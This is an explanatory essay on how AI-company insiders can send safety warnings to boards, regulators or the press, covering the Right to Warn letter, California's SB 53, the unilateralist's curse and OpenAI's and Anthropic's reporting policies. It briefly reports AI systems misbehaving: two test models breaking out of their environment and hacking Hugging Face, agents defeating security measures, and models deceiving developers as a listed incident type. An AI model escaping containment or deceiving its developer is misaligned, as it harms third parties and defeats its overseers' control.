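# Sending AI safety warnings to regulators and boards instead of the press

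## Who can receive a warning, and what the Right to Warn letter asked for

People who work inside AI companies learn things about their systems that outsiders cannot check. An engineer may have watched a model fail an unpublished safety test, or may know that a public assurance leaves out a serious weakness. An engineer who concludes that lives are at stake has to decide whom to tell. Sharing such non-public information outside the ordinary chain of work is a *disclosure*, and whoever receives it is the *recipient*. A *confidential channel* is a route to a recipient who is expected to publish neither the warning nor the name of the person who brought it. Giving the information to a journalist, or posting it oneself, is *public disclosure*.

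Much of the argument about whistleblowing in AI is over whether an insider should go to a board or regulator before the press. Those who favor starting with a confidential warning point out that one person acting alone may be wrong, and that a published mistake can't be taken back. Critics reply that a board or agency can receive a warning and do nothing.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after the press took up the story.

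### The recipients

The nearest recipient is a manager, and telling one hardly counts as a disclosure. A manager can clear up a misunderstanding within hours, or order another test and hold up a release. But a manager can also let the matter drop, and by then the company knows who raised the concern.

A board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but directors depend heavily on the company's staff for technical advice and are responsible for its commercial success. A warning that goes no further than the board stays inside the company.

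Outside the company, a government authority such as a state attorney general can demand documents and go to court, within its statutory powers. Those powers may be limited. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of California's 2025 law on advanced AI, LawAI notes that the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in where nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Authorities have nonetheless begun to ask for warnings. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to use a portal that takes anonymous complaints, according to a local news report, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). An insider who has written to an authority can stop cooperating but cannot call off an investigation, and the authority may pass the report to other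 parts of government.

An independent body might be a state-run safety institute that tests models, an outside organisation that evaluates a developer's models or safety measures, or an ombudsperson who hears complaints in confidence. Such a body can often judge a technical claim better than a prosecutor's office can. It usually cannot make the company act, so its influence comes from telling someone else that the concern is sound. As long as it keeps the warning confidential, only a few more people learn the information.

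The press has no formal power either, but it can put a warning in front of legislators, customers and rival companies at once, which was roughly what moved OpenAI to act in Kokotajlo's case. It also reaches people who would misuse the information, and nobody can recall a published document. If the warning includes a working method for getting dangerous help out of a model, publishing it does some of the damage the insider feared.

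Insiders have a reason to try the confidential recipients first, because they can still go to a newspaper after telling the board but can't warn the board in confidence after going to a newspaper. This reason holds only if the early steps do little to harm the insider's position, and they may do more. They take time and alert the employer. LawAI thinks companies can probably work out who filed an anonymous internal report, especially when few people are entitled to file one. An insider who loses their job or access to the evidence also loses some of the later options.

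### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a more exact form of the worry about people acting alone, which it calls the unilateralist's curse. It considers a group in which every member can take some action without the others' consent. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has only a fallible estimate of whether the action would do good. The most optimistic member can go ahead alone, so the group acts too often. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone overestimates the benefit enough to act when they shouldn't.

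Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as one example. Until the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether that was a mistake. They are more certain that Thomas Austin made one in 1859, when he decided on his own that releasing a few rabbits in Australia would do little harm.

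Suppose ten engineers have seen the same alarming test result, and publishing it in full would do more harm than good. Nine of them see this, but the tenth overestimates the benefit and calls a reporter. The tenth engineer isn't being selfish or generally inclined towards publicity, and could as easily have underestimated the benefit. The average of the ten judgments would have been right, but any one of them can go to the press alone, so the group ends up acting on the most extreme judgment.

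Bostrom and colleagues describe three solutions. The members can share their evidence and reasoning until they agree. Each can lower a favourable estimate of the benefits of acting, because whoever feels moved to act is probably the person in the group most in favour of it. Or each can keep a private opinion but leave the decision to a vote or to an institution with authority over the matter. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the first solution is a problem for disclosures, because comparing notes widely may itself release the information the group is arguing about.

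Sending a warning to a confidential recipient is a case of the third. The insider still acts alone and doesn't need to find out what the other nine think, but someone else decides what happens next. A mistaken warning then takes up a few days of a regulator's time, while a mistaken leak would do much more harm. This is why the choice of recipient looks like a remedy for the curse, but how much review lowers the chance of error depends on how the recipient reaches its decision. It also depends on everyone using the channel, because the leak still happens if nine engineers write to the attorney general and the tenth calls a reporter.

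Confidential channels also carry the opposite risk, that too few warnings get through. When any one member of a group can block an action, the group acts too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A warning that must pass a manager, then a company lawyer, then a board committee can be blocked by any of them. Their model assumes that people err at random around the truth, but a company's officers have a financial reason to err toward blocking. Bostrom and colleagues do acknowledge that deferring to existing institutions may mean deferring to biased ones.

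They also raise the objection that matters most for whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with clearance to read the papers presumably thought he should not leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. One reply is to let outsiders vote too, since many of them would have voted for release. Another is that people may remember the leaks that turned out well and forget the rest. They admit it is "not at all clear" that general conformity would have made things better in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, goes a little too far in reading this as a concession that the historical record does not support their principle.

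Whether staff disclose too much or too little depends on the workplace. The unilateralist's curse predicts too many disclosures only if nothing else holds people back. Bostrom and colleagues accept that more conformity makes matters worse in a group that already leans against acting alone. An AI company that can threaten a departing researcher's shares may well be such a group. If so, its staff may be disclosing too little even though the curse is real.

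### What the letter asked for

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven came from OpenAI. Seven signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six stayed anonymous, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, which is some evidence for the letter's claim that employees fear retaliation. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

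The signatories argued that companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak obligations to share what they know with governments. Employees could provide this information, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to complain only to the companies. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

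The Right to Warn letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles. First, a company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits an employee has already earned. Second, it will provide a verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. Third, it will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with any of these recipients or the public, provided that they protect trade secrets. Fourth, it will not retaliate against people who make confidential information public "after other processes have failed".

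The signatories accept that employees should take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation before going public, but not as a substitute for it, once an adequate anonymous process for doing so exists. Until then, they want employees to keep their freedom to tell the public. If the process exists and fails, the fourth principle protects those who then go public.

Under this bargain, the process has to reach all three recipients, so a good internal hotline would not meet the condition, even combined with a helpful regulator. The letter does not define an adequate process or specify who decides that it has failed. In practice the insider decides, so the unilateralist's curse applies again at this later stage. Of ten people who have used the process, the one who thinks worst of the response will be the first to call it a failure.

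In a response reported by TIME, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The response did not address any of the four principles. Google DeepMind did not comment.

### What California enacted

The letter addressed companies, and the closest thing to a legal answer came from California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener whose whistleblower protections extended to contractors, advisers and board members. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out a "trust but verify" approach in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check what they say.

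Wiener based a second bill on that report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who make a protected report. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must set up an internal channel for these reports.

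A *covered employee* is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes injury or loss; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control that causes injury or death; and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI finds the definition of a covered employee unclear. It could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide.

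A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large.

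An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of how much falls below that threshold. Two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that this triggered none of the Act's disclosure rules, and that OpenAI then asked the state to extend the Act to models still in training or evaluation. To be protected by the Act for reporting a catastrophic risk, an employee who had spotted the weakness beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to believe that it threatened harm on the scale the Act specifies.

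Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees, and the San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower coverage to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that if too many people had the protection, the number who might use it unfairly against companies would rise steeply. This is similar to the reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance of error grows with the number of people who can act. The argument is weaker here because the Act protects reports to confidential recipients, and a mistaken report to an attorney general does far less harm than a mistaken leak. The paper's own comparison understates the Act's protection by listing SB 53 as giving none before harm occurs. The Act covers reports of foreseeable risks and of developers breaking its rules,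 and neither kind of report requires that harm has already occurred. Employees outside the covered group can also report breaches of the Act under California's older whistleblower law.

Set against the letter, the Act gives a partial answer.

| What the signatories asked for | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No bans on criticism over risk, no loss of earned benefits | Bars contracts and policies that stop covered employees from telling the listed recipients; no rule on public criticism |
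| Anonymous route to the board | Yes, at large frontier developers |
| Route to regulators | Protects reports to the state attorney general or a federal authority |
| Route to an independent organisation | None |
| Protection for going public after other processes fail | None |

The Act does not mention former employees either, though they made up most of the letter's signatories. The signatories' condition for going to confidential recipients first is still unmet in California, because one of their three recipients is missing. The state has taken a small step towards supplying it. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law under which California will certify independent organisations to review AI models for safety, and State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists the law among the state's responses to AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures. Moses (2026)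 points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that nothing requires a company to undergo such an audit. These organisations will examine models, and neither source mentions any role for them in hearing from the people who build the models.

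## How review by a recipient changes the chance of error

Supporters of confidential review expect it to catch the one insider in ten who badly overrates the case for speaking. A simplified version of Bostrom and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how often it would.

Suppose that releasing a piece of inside information is worth either +1 (a good warning) or -1 (a harmful disclosure). Each insider estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and speaks up if the estimate is above zero. An insider then judges a case correctly about 84% of the time. The percentages in this example are calculated from these assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a real company.

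### One reviewer

Suppose ten insiders could each make a harmful disclosure, and each independently has an 84.1% chance of correctly holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.841^10, or about 18%, so at least one discloses about 82% of the time.

If the insider who speaks goes to a reviewer who is just as fallible but makes independent errors, the chance that a harmful disclosure gets out falls from 82% to about 13%, because the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful disclosure only 16% of the time. But the reviewer also stops 16% of good warnings, and nearly all of those would have come out if the ten insiders had been free to publish.

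Review helps less when only one insider knows. That insider gives about 84% of good warnings and the reviewer passes 84% of those, so 71% get through. The share of harmful disclosures that get through falls from 16% to 2.5%. If good and harmful cases are equally common and equally important, the average error rate is 15.9% with or without the reviewer, because the reviewer blocks as many good warnings as harmful disclosures. With two informed insiders, review cuts the average error rate from 16% to 11%, and with ten, from 41% to 14%.

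Bostrom and colleagues illustrate why with a deliberately silly rule that lets only the tallest person able to act decide. Height is unrelated to optimism, so the rule removes the group's bias toward acting. In their five-person simulation, it does nearly as well as a much more elaborate calculation. A single reviewer helps in the same way, by replacing the most enthusiastic insider's judgment with one ordinary judgment, which is still wrong 16% of the time.

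Ten insiders will get a harmful disclosure approved 13% of the time if one reviewer judges the matter once. If an agency instead hands each report to whichever official is free, each report is judged independently, and the figure rises to 22.5%.

### Screening and pooling

A recipient can *screen* a single report by saying yes or no to it, or *pool* the judgments of several informed people before deciding. Averaging the estimates of all ten insiders reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 0.32, and the average falls on the wrong side of zero about 0.1% of the time. Voting is a little less accurate because it ignores how strongly each person feels. Nine insiders who vote yes or no are wrong 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.13% for the average of their estimates.

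A channel that handles reports one by one can't average the estimates of all insiders, even if several people write in, because insiders who think the information should stay secret have no reason to send a report. Averaging only the reports that arrive would be useless. Among insiders who misjudge a harmful disclosure badly enough to report it, the average estimate is about +0.5, so every harmful disclosure would look beneficial.

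Counting the reports works much better. On average, eight or nine of the ten insiders will report a good warning, and one or two will report a harmful disclosure. A recipient who acts only on six or more reports lets through 0.2% of harmful disclosures and stops 1.3% of good warnings.

| Arrangement, with ten informed insiders | Harmful disclosures that get out | Good warnings that get out |
|---|---|---|
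| Anyone may act alone | 82% | nearly 100% |
| One reviewer decides | 13% | 84% |
| Recipient acts on six or more reports | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| Recipient averages all ten estimates | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The recipient can use a count, though, only if it knows roughly how many people could have reported and those people are willing to report. If fear stops four out of five would-be reporters, the recipient will receive exactly one report for about 32% of good warnings and about 24% of harmful disclosures, so a lone report is very weak evidence of which kind it is.

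Acting on a count can also expose the people who reported. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study an auditor who receives confidential reports about several organisations and, at each step, audits the one with the most reports since its last audit. An organisation that is audited can guess who reported it if only a few employees knew about the problem. Richter and Kusner think this risk is especially acute in AI, where insiders are likely to notice many dangers before outsiders can.

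Richter and Kusner propose making the choice of audits partly random, so that a company can never be sure a report caused one. They measure protection with a number, δ (delta), and require that seeing the whole sequence of audits improve a company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed a particular report by at most half of δ. They prove that picking an organisation at random some of the time and otherwise auditing the most-reported one is nearly worthless. With ten organisations and δ set at 0.1, an auditor who ignores the reports misses the most-reported organisation 90% of the time, and the partly random auditor still misses it at least 80% of the time. Adding random noise to running totals of the reports does much better in their simulations, provided that the most-reported organisation is far enough ahead of the next.

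The guarantee protects reporters by limiting how much any single report can change the audits. With δ at 0.1, one report can raise the chance of an audit by at most ten percentage points. If only one insider reports a problem, the auditor must therefore largely disregard the report.

### Reviewers who know less, or want something

An attorney general who cannot examine an AI model may have to rely on the insider's account of it. A reviewer who works from the same evidence and makes the same errors will approve whatever the insider approves. With ten insiders, a harmful disclosure then gets through 82% of the time, the same as with no review. Review still helps when the errors only partly overlap. If half the variance in the errors comes from a shared source, a lone insider and a reviewer together pass 6% of harmful disclosures, compared with 2.5% when their errors are independent.

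Overlap harms pooling even more. With the same overlap among the ten insiders, averaging their estimates gives the wrong answer 9% of the time instead of 0.1%, and adding a thousand more people would not bring the error rate below about 8%. This could realistically happen in a company where everyone has read the same internal test report. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a similar problem in research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics challenged them, the researchers tended to fall back on internal reviews and on reviewers with closely aligned priorities.

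A reviewer may also be independent but less expert than the insiders. If the reviewer's errors are twice as large as theirs, the reviewer approves 31% of harmful reports and stops 31% of good ones.

Conflicts of interest do the most damage to good warnings. Suppose a reviewer with a stake in the company's success passes only reports with an estimate above 2. This reviewer stops 84% of good warnings but passes only about 0.1% of harmful reports, so anyone who judged the channel by its mistaken disclosures would think it excellent. OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through the company's legal team, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and company lawyers have an obvious reason to set a high threshold.

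Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes can take too long. If a warning loses 10% of its remaining value each month, it loses 19% in two months and 27% in three. The two-month loss is already larger than the 16% of good warnings that an ordinary reviewer stops by mistake. Delaying a disclosure that was a bad idea does no harm, so a recipient who worries mainly about leaks has little reason to hurry.

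### More than one recipient

Adding a second reviewer can make matters better or worse, depending on whether both must agree or either can act alone. If both must agree, only 2.5% of harmful reports pass, but only 71% of good ones do. If either can act alone, 97.5% of good reports pass, but so do 29% of harmful ones, compared with 16% under a single reviewer. This recreates the unilateralist's curse among the recipients. An insider who can try five agencies in turn, any of which can act alone, will get a harmful report through 58% of the time.

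Internal channels tend to require several people to approve a warning in turn. If each of three reviewers wrongly rejects 16% of good warnings, together they will stop about 40%, even if all are honest and none consults the others.

A committee can pass fewer harmful reports and more good ones than a single reviewer. If two out of three independent reviewers must approve, 7% of harmful reports and 93% of good ones pass. For organisations in general, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares committees with reviewers who must all approve and with reviewers who can each approve alone. It also counts the working hours committees use as a drawback. When an insider has an urgent warning, the delay in convening three experts may do more harm than the mistakes they would prevent.

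The model treats every approval of a harmful disclosure as equally bad, as though the recipient had published the information. Since a regulator's mistaken investigation does much less harm than a leak, having several regulators to choose from is safer than having several newspapers.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues' general advice, the *principle of conformity*, is for anyone who is acting for the common good and is one of several people able to take, or block, some step alone. Such a person should reduce their likelihood of doing so "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse", meaning a level that, judged in advance, leaves the group with no bias either way. Their slogan for the principle is "comply in action, defy in thought", and reporting to a recipient is one way to follow it.

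An insider can also follow the principle without any recipient, by demanding a stronger case before speaking. In the model, if each of the ten insiders speaks only when their estimate exceeds 1.5, a harmful disclosure gets out 6% of the time and a good warning 97.5% of the time. Both figures are better than the single reviewer's. At least one of the ten is very likely to have an estimate that high when the warning is good, but probably none will when the disclosure is harmful. In Bostrom and colleagues' own version, where the true value can be any number, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and rises to 1 for four. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that if everyone shares the same goal and already follows the best common rule, nobody can do better by departing from it alone.

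Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do these calculations in practice. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, is more hopeful. It starts from the idea that the curse applies to people who act on their first impression. A more careful insider notices that their choice matters only if nobody else speaks, in which case the others probably think disclosure is a bad idea. That is a reason to stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way, silence is no longer evidence of what the others think, and each insider has reason to trust their own judgment again. In the stable outcome, people who favour disclosure speak only some of the time.

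The post gives an example with fifteen people who are each right 75% of the time and can't talk to each other. In that case, someone who favours disclosure should speak with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, a harmful disclosure then gets out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% when all fifteen act on their first impressions. A majority vote would get it wrong less than 2% of the time, so pooling their judgments is much more reliable than careful reasoning by each person alone.

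The evidence on whether people reason like this is mixed. The post cites a study in which firms bidding in federal auctions behaved impressively rationally. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign on behalf of possibly conscious AI systems, cites evidence that people in fields including AI research, medicine and law reason in ways that lead to the curse. The essay's evidence seems the better guide to an AI company's staff, because bidding firms get regular practice and lose money when they get it wrong, whereas most insiders will face this decision once.

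The essay also suggests having someone look for flaws in a plan before acting on it. In its example, ten organisations each misjudge a tricky case 10% of the time, so the chance that none of them gets it wrong is about 35%. If criticism from inside and outside cuts each one's error rate to 3%, that chance rises to 74%. An insider might get some of this benefit by talking to a lawyer or a trusted colleague before reporting.

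### Objections to the principle

In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, David Hornbein objects that loyalty, lawsuits and the fear of losing a promotion already hold people back. He thinks that those who want someone to hold back should argue from the specific harm. He also thinks that where sharing information is plainly dangerous, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger.

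In the model, a reviewer mostly blocks good warnings when insiders already fear their employer. Suppose this fear means that each of ten insiders speaks only if their estimate is above 2. They release a harmful disclosure 1.3% of the time, and 82% of good warnings come out. Adding an honest reviewer barely changes the rate of harmful disclosures, which is already low, but cuts the share of good warnings that come out to 69%.

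However, the same figures are the best argument for a confidential channel. A lone insider who is this afraid reveals only 16% of good warnings. If a safe channel removed the fear, 71% would still get through an honest review. Most of the benefit would come from persuading the insider to speak at all, which depends on the channel being safe.

A reader's comment on Hornbein's post objects that the curse assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, but many of the officials who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. The people best placed to judge a warning inside an AI company are often those who built the system. If they have convinced themselves that it is safe, a vote among them will repeat the mistake. A poll of current staff would also leave out anyone who had resigned over the issue. Bostrom and colleagues see a similar problem with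 limiting a vote to people able to act, since some may be unable to act only because they had already decided the project was a bad idea.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier draft of the 2016 paper, includes objections that the published version shortened or dropped. One is that the principle helps already powerful groups stay coordinated. For example, a criminal cartel is easier to hold together if each boss defers to the others.

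Deference may also wear away the independent judgment that review depends on. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) presents a model in which researchers learn from their neighbours but also like to agree with them. This preference for agreement generally leads the community to worse results, and in some networks it leaves the group permanently split. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) adds that groups need independent judgment only occasionally, when familiar routines fail, but have to maintain it all the time. A group that rewards approval can therefore lose it without anyone intending to. These results are theoretical, but they matter for pooling, which depends on the ten estimates being independent. Under the slogan, insiders would keep forming their own views while deferring in what they do, but it is unclear whether people can keep the two separate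 for years.

Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse but thinks existing institutions usually keep it under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. By the same reasoning, an insider can set a lower bar for telling a competent regulator than for telling a reporter. Armstrong thinks the curse needs most attention where such safeguards are missing, which he expects with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. The lack of safeguards strengthens the argument for caution about publishing, but it also means the regulator may not be competent yet.

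### What real channels lack

The staff of an ordinary hotline don't hear from the nine insiders who decided not to write. An attorney general can interview them during an investigation, but only after someone finds the first report convincing enough to open one, so the report is screened before the insiders' judgments can be pooled. The attorney general also usually won't know how many people had the same information. Recipients have difficulty learning whether their bar is too high, because a good warning they wrongly dismissed may never come to light, while a mistaken disclosure is visible to everyone.

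*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines thirty whistleblowers from fifteen industries, in cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Its findings suggest that a whistleblower programme works better if it rewards and protects people, accepts anonymous reports, has enough staff and money, and advises those who are still deciding whether to come forward. Protection and anonymity address the fear that keeps insiders silent, while advice could correct some of their errors before they report. Because everyone in the sample blew the whistle, the study can show less about what would have persuaded those who never did.

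The model more easily supports giving recipients staff and money. Unlike the reviewer in the model, a real recipient can look for more evidence. A recipient who averages four independent pieces of evidence, each as good as one insider's estimate, will be wrong 2.3% of the time instead of 16%. But if the recipient gathers them one at a time and each takes a month, a good warning will lose about a third of its value before the recipient acts. A larger staff could gather all four in the first month.

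## Reporting to the company and its board

The company that built an AI model already has the evidence behind a warning about the model, while a prosecutor may need months to collect it. The company's managers can pull the test records, question the people who ran the tests and have them rerun the tests the same week. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to raise such warnings internally.

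### SB 53's internal process

The rules are in section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full. A covered employee may use the process if they believe in good faith that their information indicates that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act's transparency rules, for instance by misleading the public about such a risk. The developer must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not brief an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

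That exception lifts the company's duty to brief the accused executive, but it doesn't forbid anyone from telling them. It also applies only if the employee alleges wrongdoing. An engineer who reports that the company rushed a release, without accusing whoever approved it, should expect the chief executive to see the report at the next briefing.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could tell the person who filed a report every month that it is still investigating. A report filed the day after a quarterly briefing can take three months to reach a director, and a warning loses value with delay. LawAI nonetheless counts the briefings as a strength, because they let directors oversee the reporting channel. Its main complaint is that the Act requires a "reasonable" process without defining the word. A company could hand the process to its own lawyers, whose duty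 is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report.

The Act also has one standard for using the channel and a stricter one for protection against retaliation. Using the channel requires only good faith, which roughly means honest belief. A retaliation claim under section 1107.1 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or breach exists, so the belief must rest on facts that would persuade a reasonable person. Suppose an engineer hears from a colleague that a model has given a tester a workable recipe for a nerve agent, and reports it without having seen the results. A court might well decide that the engineer was honest but lacked reasonable cause. As LawAI points out, such a person has used the channel correctly but has no claim under the section if the company identifies and punishes them. This gap is odd because a tentative warning is the kind that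 a quick internal check can settle.

Employees who have reasonable cause get fairly strong protection. Once they show that their report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether it would frighten other employees. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company than the state's fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation and which LawAI considers too little to deter a large frontier developer.

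A company can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous report from what it says. Suppose 150 people may use the channel, ten of them worked on the test that a report describes, and two of those ten objected to the results in a meeting. The company can't trace the message, but its chance of guessing the author rises from one in 150 to one in two. Opening the channel to every employee would help with reports about widely known matters but not with this one, because its details point to so few people. Answering an investigator's follow-up questions may reveal more. The Act doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who wrote a report.

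### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's board announced a whistleblower hotline in March 2024, and the company opened it the next month as the Integrity Line. The current rules are in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January. Anthropic describes its reporting channel in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. It issued version 3.4 of the policy in July 2026.

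| | SB 53's minimum | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees | All staff, interns and contractors | Staff |
| Subject | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Any risk of harm from its products, and misconduct | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives reports | Left to the company | In-house Compliance team | The officer responsible for the policy, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
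| What the board receives | Reports and responses, every quarter | Safety concerns "as appropriate" | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of a confirmed one involving a material safety risk |

OpenAI accepts a wider range of warnings than SB 53 covers. People can report a concern without showing that fifty lives are at stake, and contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, may report too. OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that a safety concern needs to be "further addressed". This test is much easier to meet than SB 53's, because an engineer can more easily show that a concern deserves another look than that a catastrophe is foreseeable.

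OpenAI promises less to people who raise safety concerns than to people who report misconduct. The Compliance team discusses a safety concern with experts inside the company and may conclude that the right people have already made the decision or are making it. It can also pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. For misconduct reports, it makes commitments including a check for conflicts of interest and, normally, an update within 30 days.

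OpenAI (2026) lists the company's legal team among those that handle reports of broken laws or policies, so Transformer's objection to the conflict of interest still partly applies. Neither company promises to bring in outside lawyers.

Two of OpenAI's assurances are now weaker. In the earlier version of its policy, OpenAI (2024) forbade staff to try to identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line, and described a process for sending certain kinds of concern directly to the board's Audit Committee. The general rules of the 2026 policy don't include that ban, but OpenAI says that it can't identify anonymous reporters from metadata and will respect their wish for anonymity. It now says it "may" notify the Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

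Anthropic promises to tell its directors about every report of a possible breach, including those the company could not confirm, and to send any report about the responsible officer's conduct to at least one director. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, which was one of the Right to Warn letter's demands.

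The subject matter is much narrower, though. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, analyzed an earlier version and stressed that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy. An employee who thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy itself allows something dangerous has no breach to report. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists two other routes for safety concerns, an emergency alert system and a general forum, but describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous. Anthropic treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53.

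Version 3.4 also restricted access to Anthropic's full Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every few months. Anthropic used to give the full text to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. This lowers the risk of a leak, but fewer people can now tell whether the public version leaves out something important, and anyone who reports an omission is easier to identify.

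Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, sets a demanding standard. Whoever handles reports should be able, without asking permission, to open an investigation, even into senior management, and to hire outside experts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises this in the policies described here.

Employees may also be unable to enforce what the companies do promise. AIWI warns that an internal policy gives staff no legal rights unless the company explicitly says it does and has not disclaimed those rights in the employment contract. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. But a figure near 90% is roughly what one would expect even if internal and external reporting were equally risky, because most whistleblowers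 report internally first. In an article on tips to the US financial regulator, Texas McCombs, the University of Texas business school, puts the share of employee whistleblowers who had first gone to their company at about 83%.

### The memos to OpenAI's independent directors

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, confided his concerns about the chief executive, Sam Altman, to Helen Toner, a fellow director. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, described this as a starting point for Altman's dismissal. Sutskever prepared a 52-page document for the independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, at their request. According to 97.9 WEVE, he confirmed at the trial that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another, and that he had thought for at least a year about removing him.

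Sutskever sent the document in a form that erased itself because he worried about a leak. He said in a deposition that he did not send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

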